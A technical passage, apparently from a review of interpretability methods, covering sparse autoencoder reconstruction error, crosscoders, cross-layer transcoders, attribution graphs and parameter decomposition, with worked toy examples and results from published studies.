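The two figures are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a loss of 1.80, which rises to 1.97 with the SAE in place and to 11.4 with the activation set to zero. The SAE then recovers 98.2% of the loss. But loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute might also reach 1.97. The 10% figure expresses the rise in loss in terms of training compute, a more informative unit. It doesn't identify what the altered model gets wrong, or mean that nine-tenths of GPT-4's computation lies in the error.

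A later measurement on a much smaller model gave a similar figure. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, compared Pythia 160M with copies of itself saved during training. With an SAE on the residual stream of the sixth layer, the model was about as good as a copy that had seen 10% of the training data. With a transcoder for that layer's MLP, it was about as good as one that had seen 25%. These figures are rough, because the saved copies' loss on the test prompts didn't fall steadily. They are probably also too high, since a model stopped a tenth of the way through training is usually worse than one trained to completion on that much data.

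These figures are each for a single dictionary. When every layer has one, each dictionary after the first receives inputs that already contain the errors of earlier ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that if the replacements copied each MLP's computation exactly, it would hardly matter whether they received the original inputs or the altered ones.

Researchers can also reduce the loss by adapting the model to its dictionary, as *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) does with small changes to the model's weights. The latents then fit the adapted network better, but researchers wanted to explain the original network.

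### Predicting the error from the activation

Larger dictionaries have smaller errors, but the errors don't seem to be approaching zero. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results levels off with 9% of the variance unexplained, however much compute is used to train the dictionary. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. This limit was lower when more latents could be active.

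Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what the error consists of. They used released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of these they fitted two linear predictions,

$$\lVert e \rVert_2^2 \approx a \cdot h + a_0, \qquad e \approx B h + b_0,$$

and they tested both on the remainder. The first predicts the size of the error from a single direction $a$ in the activation. It usually accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in squared length, and the study's headline figure is over 90%. The second predicts the error vector itself. It accounted for about half of the error overall, with a range from 15% to 72%, and did worse for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents.

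Shrinkage can't be the main reason the error is predictable. The reconstructions in Gemma Scope are about 10% too short, which alone would make the error partly a multiple of $h$, but the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with $h$.

Missing latents would explain both results. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for a feature with direction $y$, at right angles to all the others. The error then contains $(y \cdot h)\,y$, which is a linear function of $h$. Now suppose that several features are missing and that feature $i$ always has the same size $s_i$ when present. The squared length of the error is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the missing features that are present, and

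$$\sum_{i\ \text{present}} s_i^2 = \Big(\sum_{i\ \text{missing}} s_i\, y_i\Big) \cdot h,$$

so one direction predicts it exactly. With overlapping directions and varying sizes, the prediction is only approximate.

Missing features needn't be the whole story. Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder $D(h)$, which could be noise or structure that doesn't reduce to a few directions. An SAE with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common features, but gets their sizes and directions slightly wrong. Its error is then

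$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i y_i}_{\text{features not learned}} + \underbrace{D(h)}_{\text{dense structure}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat w_i \hat y_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}},$$

where $w_i$ is the true size of feature $i$, and $\hat w_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the dictionary's versions of its size and direction.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the linearly predictable part of the error, $Bh + b_0$, linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. If an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the linear prediction accounts for half of that, each part is 10% of the total variance.

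They then compared dictionaries of different widths with about 60 active latents each. In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also shrank a little. One would expect this if wider dictionaries learn more features but still make the same kinds of errors with the ones they have. Larger dictionaries also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

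When Engels and colleagues extended the curves to still wider dictionaries, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear part. Some linear error would then remain however many latents a dictionary had, and dense structure could plausibly explain it. They suspect that linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense structure, and that nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the dictionary itself.

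They tested this interpretation on artificial activations, treating SAE reconstructions as the original data. They could then delete latents and add noise to either the activations or the reconstructions. Their estimate of dense structure had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. But the method failed on activations built from random directions, where it found nonlinear error even though they had added no noise. The two parts correspond to different sources only if real features are arranged more like SAE latents than like random directions.

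The differences between linear and nonlinear error were small on real activations. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a 16,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on readability. If nonlinear error were purely a by-product of the dictionary, one might expect a larger gap. In another test, the squared length of the linear error was easier to predict from the activation, which again suggests that the linear part contains more unlearned features.

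Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to the part's size. This doesn't show that the nonlinear part contains missing computation, because adding back errors that the dictionary itself introduced also reduces the loss, by cancelling them.

Engels and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they kept the dictionary's directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of the same number of latents. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause. Second, they predicted the error in layer 20 from the dictionaries for earlier parts of the network that feed into that layer. Each earlier dictionary accounted for 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. These predictions are useful for tracing a circuit,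 but they leave most of the error unexplained.

### Errors of the same size

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE reconstruction errors matter more than their size suggests. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's reconstruction or a point the same distance from the original in a random direction. On the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence.

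A random direction is a lenient comparison, though, because much of a random error can fall in dimensions that later layers ignore. Suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions and later layers respond to only 100 of them. On average, a tenth of a random error's squared length lies in those 100 dimensions, so a random error of length $\varepsilon$ has a length of only about $0.32\,\varepsilon$ within them. An error of the same total length that lies entirely in those dimensions changes the input that later layers respond to by about three times as much.

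According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee's gap disappeared in follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim. These studies used a more realistic comparison, moving each activation in the direction of the difference between two other activations. Gurnee's result is good evidence that an error's length understates its effect, but not that SAE errors are more harmful than other changes along directions in which real activations vary.

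Some errors may even be harmless. *Prisma* (2025) reports that inserting SAE reconstructions at some layers of the image models CLIP and DINO lowered the loss. The dictionary may have removed noise. But the lower loss also shows that the modified network does not compute quite the same thing as the original.

### What the errors do in a circuit

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. After a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to predict a verb that agrees with "girls". Marks and colleagues had earlier described the circuit for this behaviour as a graph of latents and included the error at each layer as an extra node, much as later attribution graphs do.

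The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form, on a scale where 1 is the original model and 0 is a model with every node set to its average value. They used only the 16,433 prompts on which the model was confident, because the scale is unreliable when the model has no clear preference. Replacing the errors at the last token with their averages, in all but the final two layers, lowered the score to 0.13. The latents could still vary with the prompt, but they couldn't carry out the task without the errors. In a separate test that replaced the errors in four layers at a time, layers 14 to 17 mattered most.

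Next, they kept the errors at their averages but reset some latents to their original values. Resetting only the "plural subject" latent in layer 18 did nothing, although they had guessed that the errors mainly served to compute it. Resetting the 25 most important latents in that layer raised the score to about 0.6, and including layer 19 raised it to about 0.8. Across layers 16 to 21, resetting as few as three latents restored the behaviour completely.

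So the errors probably matter mostly because later latents depend on them. Those latents may depend on them because the errors contain intermediate features that the earlier dictionaries missed, or pieces of a feature that the network builds up over several layers. Removing the errors may also produce activations unlike any that later layers normally receive, so that those layers stop working properly.

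That last possibility can't explain everything, because the errors carry information about the subject. When the researchers replaced the errors in one sentence with those from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number, the model's preference moved towards the other verb form. But the errors could also carry this information if the dictionary contains the network's feature at the wrong strength. If a latent for plural subjects is 10% too weak, the error contains the missing tenth of the plural direction, and swapping errors between sentences will change the verb preference slightly.

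### Missing computation or a faulty tool

The main evidence for unlearned features is that the linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains SAEs on text from a single domain, adopts the same explanation as its working hypothesis. If it is right, each dictionary leaves out part of the computation that a larger one could include, although the required size may be impractical. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error.

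Dense structure would be a more serious problem if the network used it. If later layers read fifty independent numbers from the activation on every token, an SAE with 60 active latents would have to use most of them to represent those numbers. Adding latents to the dictionary without allowing more to be active wouldn't help. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on more than a tenth of tokens in Gemma 2 2B are real features, so networks probably do use some dense signals. But nobody has shown that such signals make up much of the remaining error. Some of it could be noise that no later layer uses, which an explanation can leave out.

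Some reconstruction error is an artefact of the dictionary itself and not evidence of missing computation. Delisle and Tan found that, on tokens with massive activations, their SAEs used about 63 of 64 active latents for directions at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error in the rest of the activation fell by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. About a third of that error in Qwen was therefore avoidable, but most of the error in the other models must have another cause.

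The same artefacts can distort experiments on latents. Suppose the dominant direction has a value of 100, and the SAE represents it with two latents, one 45 degrees to each side. Each latent has a value of about 71, and their sideways parts cancel. If a researcher switches one off, the reconstruction loses 50 along the dominant direction and gains an error of 50 sideways, where the activation was zero. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that such sideways parts accounted for 88% to 100% of the rise in loss when they switched off the most important latents. The damage comes from how the dictionary happened to divide up one direction, but a researcher might conclude that the network relies heavily on each latent. In the five most affected models, at least 43 of the 50 most important latents typically had no match in an SAE trained from another seed.

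On current evidence, the linear error probably contains many unlearned features, but the evidence linking nonlinear error to artefacts is much weaker. Researchers could test this in the verb-agreement circuit by restoring the linear and nonlinear errors separately, taking each either from the same sentence or from one whose subject differs in number. If the nonlinear error restores the behaviour equally well from either sentence, it is probably just keeping the activations realistic. If the linear error determines which verb form the model gives the higher probability, and still does so when the dictionary is much wider and its latents have the right strengths, then the network is using something that the dictionary can't represent at that sparsity.

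## Computations that span layers, and the choice of where to look

In the verb-agreement experiments, removing the reconstruction errors of some layers probably did its damage by weakening latents in later layers. A dictionary trained at one place in the network covers only one stage of a computation like this, which causes two separate difficulties. If a mechanism spans several layers, single-layer dictionaries will find fragments of it, or the same thing many times over. The researcher also has to choose where to train the dictionary, and this choice affects the latents even if every mechanism fits within one layer.

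### Fragments and repeats

Suppose a network has to detect that exactly one of two features is present. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, it can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Imagine that the MLP in layer 4 computes the first term, the MLP in layer 5 computes the second, and both write to the same direction in the residual stream. When both features are present, layer 4 writes 2 and layer 5 writes −2. A transcoder for layer 4 would find a latent that counts the features, and one for layer 5 would find a latent for both at once. Neither would find "exactly one", although that is all that later layers receive.

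In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) use the term "cross-layer superposition" for the sharing of features between layers. They point out that consecutive layers can work almost in parallel, because each adds its output to the same residual stream. A network with more layers than a computation has steps could easily spread one step over two layers.

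They also describe how repeats arise. If two features stay in the residual stream for five layers, and the network computes a third from them that is present in the last three, SAEs for each layer would find 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents for three features. Most of the arrows in a diagram of this circuit would connect a feature only to itself one layer later.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream after every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves information. Over 10 million tokens, individual latents were active at many layers, but on any one token a latent was often active at just one layer, and that layer varied between tokens. The variance of a latent's active layers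 was about a hundred times larger across tokens than within one token. Latents were active at more layers in larger models, whose neighbouring layers also have more similar activations.

One possible reason is that the network moves features to new directions between layers. An SAE with one fixed direction per latent would lose track of a feature that moved. Lindsey and colleagues found such drift in an 18-layer model, even in layers where a feature stayed strong. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a linear map for each layer, but got much the same results. That doesn't rule out drift, because the tuned lens is fitted to predict the model's output, not to line up features. Other researchers have found features in separate SAEs that keep nearly the same direction over many consecutive layers, so some features apparently do persist as Lawson and colleagues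 expected.

### Choosing a site

A researcher can train a dictionary on the residual stream, an MLP's output or an attention layer's output, at any layer of the network. In the hand-written bracket algorithm, the first attention layer outputs a single number based on the nesting depth, and the MLP after it gives each depth its own vector. A dictionary for the attention output might have one latent whose value varies with depth, whereas a dictionary for the MLP output would have a separate latent for each depth. Both would be accurate, but neither would contain the rule the MLP uses to turn the first representation into the second.

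Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary to see what changes across a real MLP. It read the residual stream just before the MLP and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups, which wrote only to the earlier stream, only to the MLP's output, or to both. One latent in the output-only group responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for individual words like these. An SAE trained on the stream before the MLP would probably have found latents for the individual words but not for the general idea.

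Latents that wrote to both places tended to have somewhat similar directions in each, but the similarity was low on average and varied a lot. So the MLP seems to pass many features along in a new direction without otherwise changing them. An SAE for either place might find such a feature, but a researcher comparing the two SAEs by direction could easily count it twice.

The best place to look can also depend on the token. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) studies image models that divide a picture into patches and add one extra token to summarise the whole picture. Latents that read at a given layer accounted for most of that layer's MLP output on patch tokens, while latents from many earlier layers contributed on the summary token.

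The latents should therefore depend to some extent on the site, because the network represents different things in different places. This dependence is a problem for anyone who wants to treat the latents as the network's parts. The weights that convert depth into separate vectors are the same wherever the researcher looks, and a list of latents from only one side of those weights doesn't describe what the weights do.

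### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary with one set of latents for several layers. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each latent $i$ has one value $z_i$ per token but a separate direction $v_i^\ell$ at every layer. A crosscoder can therefore keep track of a feature that changes direction, as long as the same inputs activate it. Training minimises

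$$\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \lVert v_i^{\ell} \rVert_2,$$

so a latent costs more if it writes to more layers.

Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder for all layers of their 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss and described the whole network's activations with far fewer active latents. This is good evidence that much of what separate SAEs find is repeated across layers. But at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss. Most of its latents wrote most strongly to one layer and gradually less to layers further away. That could mean that several layers build a feature together, or that one layer produces it and others amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling which is happening would require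 circuit analysis.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) show in *fmxcoders* that the sizes of a latent's decoder directions can also be misleading about which layers the latent depends on. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models. To measure this dependence, they set each layer's input to the crosscoder to zero in turn and recorded the change in the latent's value. They then divided the sum of these changes by the largest one, which gives 1 if the latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. The average was about 2, but the same calculation with the sizes of the decoder directions gave more than 7. So a typical latent helped reconstruct nearly every layer but got its value from about two.

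This isn't necessarily a mistake, because if a feature persists unchanged, reading it at one layer is enough to reconstruct it at every layer. But the latents that depended on few layers mostly responded to surface patterns such as digits, while those that depended on many responded to concepts such as US states. Demou and colleagues then hid random layers from the encoder during training and made latents draw their weights from a shared pattern across layers. Dependence on several layers roughly doubled, and reconstruction error fell by 25% to 50%. The fall in error suggests that ordinary crosscoders had missed shared structure. The wider dependence is weaker evidence about the network, because hiding layers during training favors latents that read from several of them.

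A crosscoder of this kind also can't show the order of a computation, since a latent that contributes to layer 3 may get its value from layer 12. Cross-layer transcoders avoid this because their latents never write to layers before the one they read.

### Building a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on Anthropic's 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and left 11.5% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and left 21.7% unexplained.

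In the full replacement model, the CLT's reconstructions replace all the MLP outputs while the attention layers run as usual, so errors can build up from layer to layer. The replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original model's prediction was correct but had less than 80% confidence, so the two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text.

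To study a single prompt, they build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt and record the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each earlier position), the normalisation scaling factors, and the error $e_m = y_m - \hat y_m$ between each MLP's output $y_m$ and the CLT's reconstruction $\hat y_m$. The local model keeps these fixed. Adding the error to the reconstruction preserves the original MLP output, as described in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*.

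The local model therefore matches the network's output exactly on that prompt, but this is true by construction. A CLT with no active latents would match just as well, because the errors would then contain the entire MLP outputs. The important measure is how much of the computation goes through latents.

### Drawing and scoring the graph

An attribution graph describes the local model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the most likely outputs. With the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds, so the effect of one node on the next is linear. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ extends the link between two ordinary transcoder latents to several layers and to attention heads:

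$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} (v_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\, u_t,$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the two latents read, $u_t$ is the encoder direction of $t$, and $J_{\ell \to t}$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry information from layer $\ell$ at one position to the input of $t$. The sum is there because $s$ writes to several layers before $t$ reads. Adding up all the edges into $t$ gives its value before the threshold.

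Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them. Haiku refused a disguised request for password-stealing software, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the latents for refusal came from.

Two scores summarise how much the errors contribute. Completeness is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from latents and tokens, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the tokens rather than at errors. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", a graph from a CLT scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while a graph from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

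The gap in replacement scores could come largely from path length. If each node gets a fifth of its input from errors, a path of $n$ steps keeps a share of $0.8^n$. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders, which would give shares of about 0.60 and 0.44. This calculation is rough because the lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that a CLT can raise the replacement score considerably without describing any single step better.

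Open dictionaries have reached scores similar to or higher than Anthropic's. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. We can't rank these against Anthropic's scores because the models and prompts differ.

A complete graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it and group similar latents by hand. For one prompt about an acronym, stronger pruning reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The published diagrams therefore show only part of a model that approximates the original network.

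### Shorter paths and merged steps

CLTs shorten graphs partly by removing repeated latents. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The CLT replaced them with latents that read at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read. It also avoids gaps in the path, because with separate transcoders, a researcher can't trace the path back past a transcoder that lacks a Copenhagen latent.

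But the network may really take those steps. The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, and the normalisation steps then shrink everything in it by the same factor, so a feature written early becomes harder to read unless later layers amplify it. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening one another over several layers, which does not appear in the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the CLT is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

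A chain of three layers shows the consequences. Let $x \ge 0$. Layer 1 writes $a = x$, layer 2 reads $a$ and writes $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, and layer 3 reads $b$ and writes $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, each in its own direction. All three numbers equal $x$, so one CLT latent that reads $x$ at layer 1 and writes to all three layers reconstructs them perfectly. Separate transcoders would need three active latents, so the sparsity penalty favours the merged version. But setting $b$ to zero also makes $c$ zero in the network, while in the CLT $c$ stays at $x$ because the latent writes to layer 3 directly.

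If layer 3 had read $a$ instead of $b$, the CLT's prediction would have been right. As with networks A and B, the CLT has the same loss for both versions, because its training uses only the results of the layers' computations, which are the same in both versions on every normal input. Separate transcoders can't distinguish the versions either, because the latent for layer 3 could read $a$ or $b$ equally well, but they at least allow for a chain. This example is the simplest version of the rewriting that *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports in its Boolean toy model.

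Ameisen and colleagues measured how far the local model departs from the original network by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the true effect. The differences grew considerably with each further layer. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed the activations better. Separate transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, but the errors grew a little faster in the largest ones. So a CLT's shorter paths don't seem to make its predictions much worse overall, but the predictions still aren't reliable over many layers.

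Cross-layer latents also split. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no latent was active on all of them. Latents became more specific as the CLTs grew.

### Attention

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show what information a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. For some behaviours, that is what researchers most want to know.

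An induction head, a well-understood mechanism, completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" by finding an earlier token that followed "Aunt" and copying it. The graph for Haiku has edges from the earlier "Sally" to latents that promote "Sally" as the next word, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods could explain this case better. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the text around the option "(B)" but left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three latents that seemed to mark a correct answer, and interventions confirmed that these were important.

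The CLT can't supply the missing part because its latents read one token position at a time, while an attention score depends on two. Before normalisation into proportions, the score between a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ has the form $h_q^{\top} M h_k$, where the matrix $M$ combines the head's query and key weights. If a dictionary writes both activations as sums of latents, the score becomes

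$$\sum_{i,j} z_i(q)\,z_j(k)\;v_i^{\top} M v_j + \text{terms with reconstruction errors}.$$

A researcher can then look for pairs of latents that raise the score, such as "the current word is *Aunt*" and "the previous word was *Aunt*". But 100 active latents at each position give 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. The score alone also doesn't determine the proportions, which depend on how it compares with the scores of all the other positions.

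Several heads may also share one computation. Suppose one head copies both colours and animals from earlier in the text, while another attends only to animals and writes the same information with the opposite sign. The animal information cancels, so together the heads copy only colours. An SAE on their combined output might find a clean colour latent, but it would not show that two heads produced it. Explaining each head's attention separately would not reveal that the two heads work together to copy colours. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that real models spread attention over heads in similar ways.

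In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues suggested training dictionaries on attention outputs or building readable replacements for whole attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues proposed attributing attention scores to pairs of latents in March 2025, and Kamath and colleagues published work on attention attribution later that year. Attention attribution is not yet a standard part of attribution graphs. Draye and colleagues still fix the attention patterns in their 2026 library and list attention attribution as an important next step. Methods that decompose the weights can split the query and key matrices themselves, which is part of their appeal.

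### Testing a graph on the original network

The best defence of attribution graphs is that they suggest specific experiments that often succeed in the original network. One graph describes how Haiku answers "36+59". Some latents compute that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, while others compute the sum's approximate size. The two paths then meet in latents for sums ending in 95. An earlier study of individual neurons also found that language models add by combining rough estimates with rules about final digits.

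Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of the latents for "ends in 6" in the original model. The latents on the final-digit path weakened, those for the rough size of the sum barely changed, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The first digit was still right, and the last was the one that 9 + 9 would give. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digit, because reversing the latents for "ends in 9" produced 91, when the answer would be 92 by the same reasoning. But the experiment supports the prediction that the two paths are separate.

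Across 20 prompts, they also switched off every latent in each graph and recorded the effects on later latents. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. Researchers outside Anthropic have built on the approach. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, describes replications and extensions by people from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

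Some of these confirmations are weaker evidence than they seem. When a researcher changes a latent, the experiment adds its decoder directions to the network's MLP outputs, and the next latent's encoder is applied to the result. With attention fixed, this is almost the same calculation that produced the edge between the two latents, so the direct effect is nearly certain to match the edge. Effects further along the path provide the real test. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of latents, often by more than switching them off, and chose the range of layers that had the largest effect. They mainly checked whether later latents and outputs changed in the expected direction. Experiments that keep attention patterns fixed also can't reveal effects that depend on changes in where the model attends.

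The answer 98 is better evidence than a match on a single edge, because the original network's later layers had to turn the change into a new answer. It supports the claim that Haiku handles the size of the sum and its final digit separately. It doesn't show whether the CLT merged several steps along either path, because either a chain of amplifying layers or a single latent that writes to all of them could produce 98. To find out, a researcher would have to interrupt the path at a middle layer and check whether the later layers still receive the signal.

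## How weight decomposition works

A cross-layer transcoder can merge several steps of a computation because its loss uses only the results of those steps. Parameter decomposition brings the weights into the loss. It treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers $\theta$ and looks for parts $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_C$, each a list of the same length, such that

$$\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_C$$

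and the network needs only a few of the parts on any one input.

In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may lie in several layers, but together they form a single direction in the space of all possible weights. Changing the weights along this direction changes the output on text that calls for the fact, while removing the direction should make no difference on other text. Since everything a network learns in training is stored in its weights, the researchers think it natural to look for mechanisms there.

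Part of a weight matrix can be idle on an input because it reads a direction in which the current activation is zero, or because it feeds neurons whose ReLUs are off. The method has to assume that a network doesn't fully use all of its weights on every input, since otherwise there would be nothing to separate.

Requiring the parts to add up to the weights is enough to tell network A from network B. Network A gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the weights 1 and −1, while B gives them 2 and 0, and no set of parts can add up to both. But this requirement barely constrains the parts, because any matrix can be written as a sum of other matrices in infinitely many ways.

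### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lists four properties that would make a set of parts good candidates for a network's mechanisms:

1. The parts add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Every set of parts that includes the needed ones is enough to produce the network's output on that input.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

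Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could count as a single part and meet the other three perfectly. The second rules out making every individual weight its own part, which would be simple and accurate but would take millions of parts to explain each output. The APD paper had only the first, second and fourth. The third came later, and most changes to the method since then have been attempts to enforce it.

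A common measure of simplicity is rank. A rank-one matrix has the form $u v^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors. It maps an activation $h$ to $(v \cdot h)\,u$, so it reads from only one direction, $v$, and writes to only one direction, $u$. A sum of $r$ such matrices has rank at most $r$.

### Five features in two dimensions

The usual first test is a toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its input $x$ is a list of five numbers, most of them zero. The network squeezes them into two numbers and then tries to rebuild the original five:

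$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

After training, the five columns of $W$ often point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If we give each column length one and set every entry of $b$ to −0.31, the matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose only the first feature is present, with value 1. Then $h$ is the first column, $W^\top h$ is $(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$, and the output is $(0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. Slightly longer columns and a larger offset would raise the 0.69 to 1.

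The matrix splits into five rank-one parts, one for each column:

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{5} w_c\, e_c^\top,$$

where $w_c$ is column $c$ and $e_c$ has a 1 in place $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Each part reads one feature and writes one corner of the pentagon. When only the first feature is present, the other four parts read zero, so we can remove them without changing anything. An input with one feature therefore needs one part.

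The second matrix, $W^\top$, splits the same way, into parts that read $w_c$ and write $e_c$. These parts do interfere, because the corners of the pentagon aren't at right angles. When only the first feature is present, the part for the second reads 0.31. But the offset subtracts 0.31, so the second output is zero whether we keep that part, remove it, or halve it. The split depends on the ReLU and the offset, so a method that ignored what happens after the matrix would not find it.

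Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, can't find these five parts. Its read directions must be at right angles to each other, and so must its write directions, so a matrix with two rows gives at most two parts. For the pentagon, these could be the two rows of $W$. The first row mixes all five features and the second mixes four, and every feature except the first needs both parts. The choice of pair is arbitrary, because the pentagon's features are spread equally in every direction and any rotation of the two rows is also a valid SVD.

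As Braun and colleagues point out, the five write directions also form an overcomplete set of directions for $h$. Decomposing the weights can therefore supply a dictionary for the activations as a by-product, and show what the network reads to produce each direction.

### Removing parts in any combination

The third requirement can look like a technicality, since one could instead remove everything the network supposedly doesn't need, all at once, and check that the output stays the same.

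Two parts can cancel each other on some input, with part A raising a token's score by 3 and part B lowering it by 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the simple test would classify both as unneeded. But removing A alone lowers the score by 3, and under the third requirement both parts count as needed. Someone whose explanation omitted them would wrongly predict that removing A has no effect on this input.

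*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a more serious counterexample, a lookup table. For every data point $x$, we make up a simple part $\theta_x$ that produces the original output on $x$ by itself, and declare it needed on $x$ and unneeded everywhere else. We then add one last part, equal to $\theta$ minus the sum of all the others, and declare that it is never needed. The parts now add up to the weights, each data point needs exactly one part, and the output is right on every data point. Yet we could make up every $\theta_x$ from a list of inputs and outputs without looking inside the network, so the table explains nothing about how the network works. It also gives no output for a new input.

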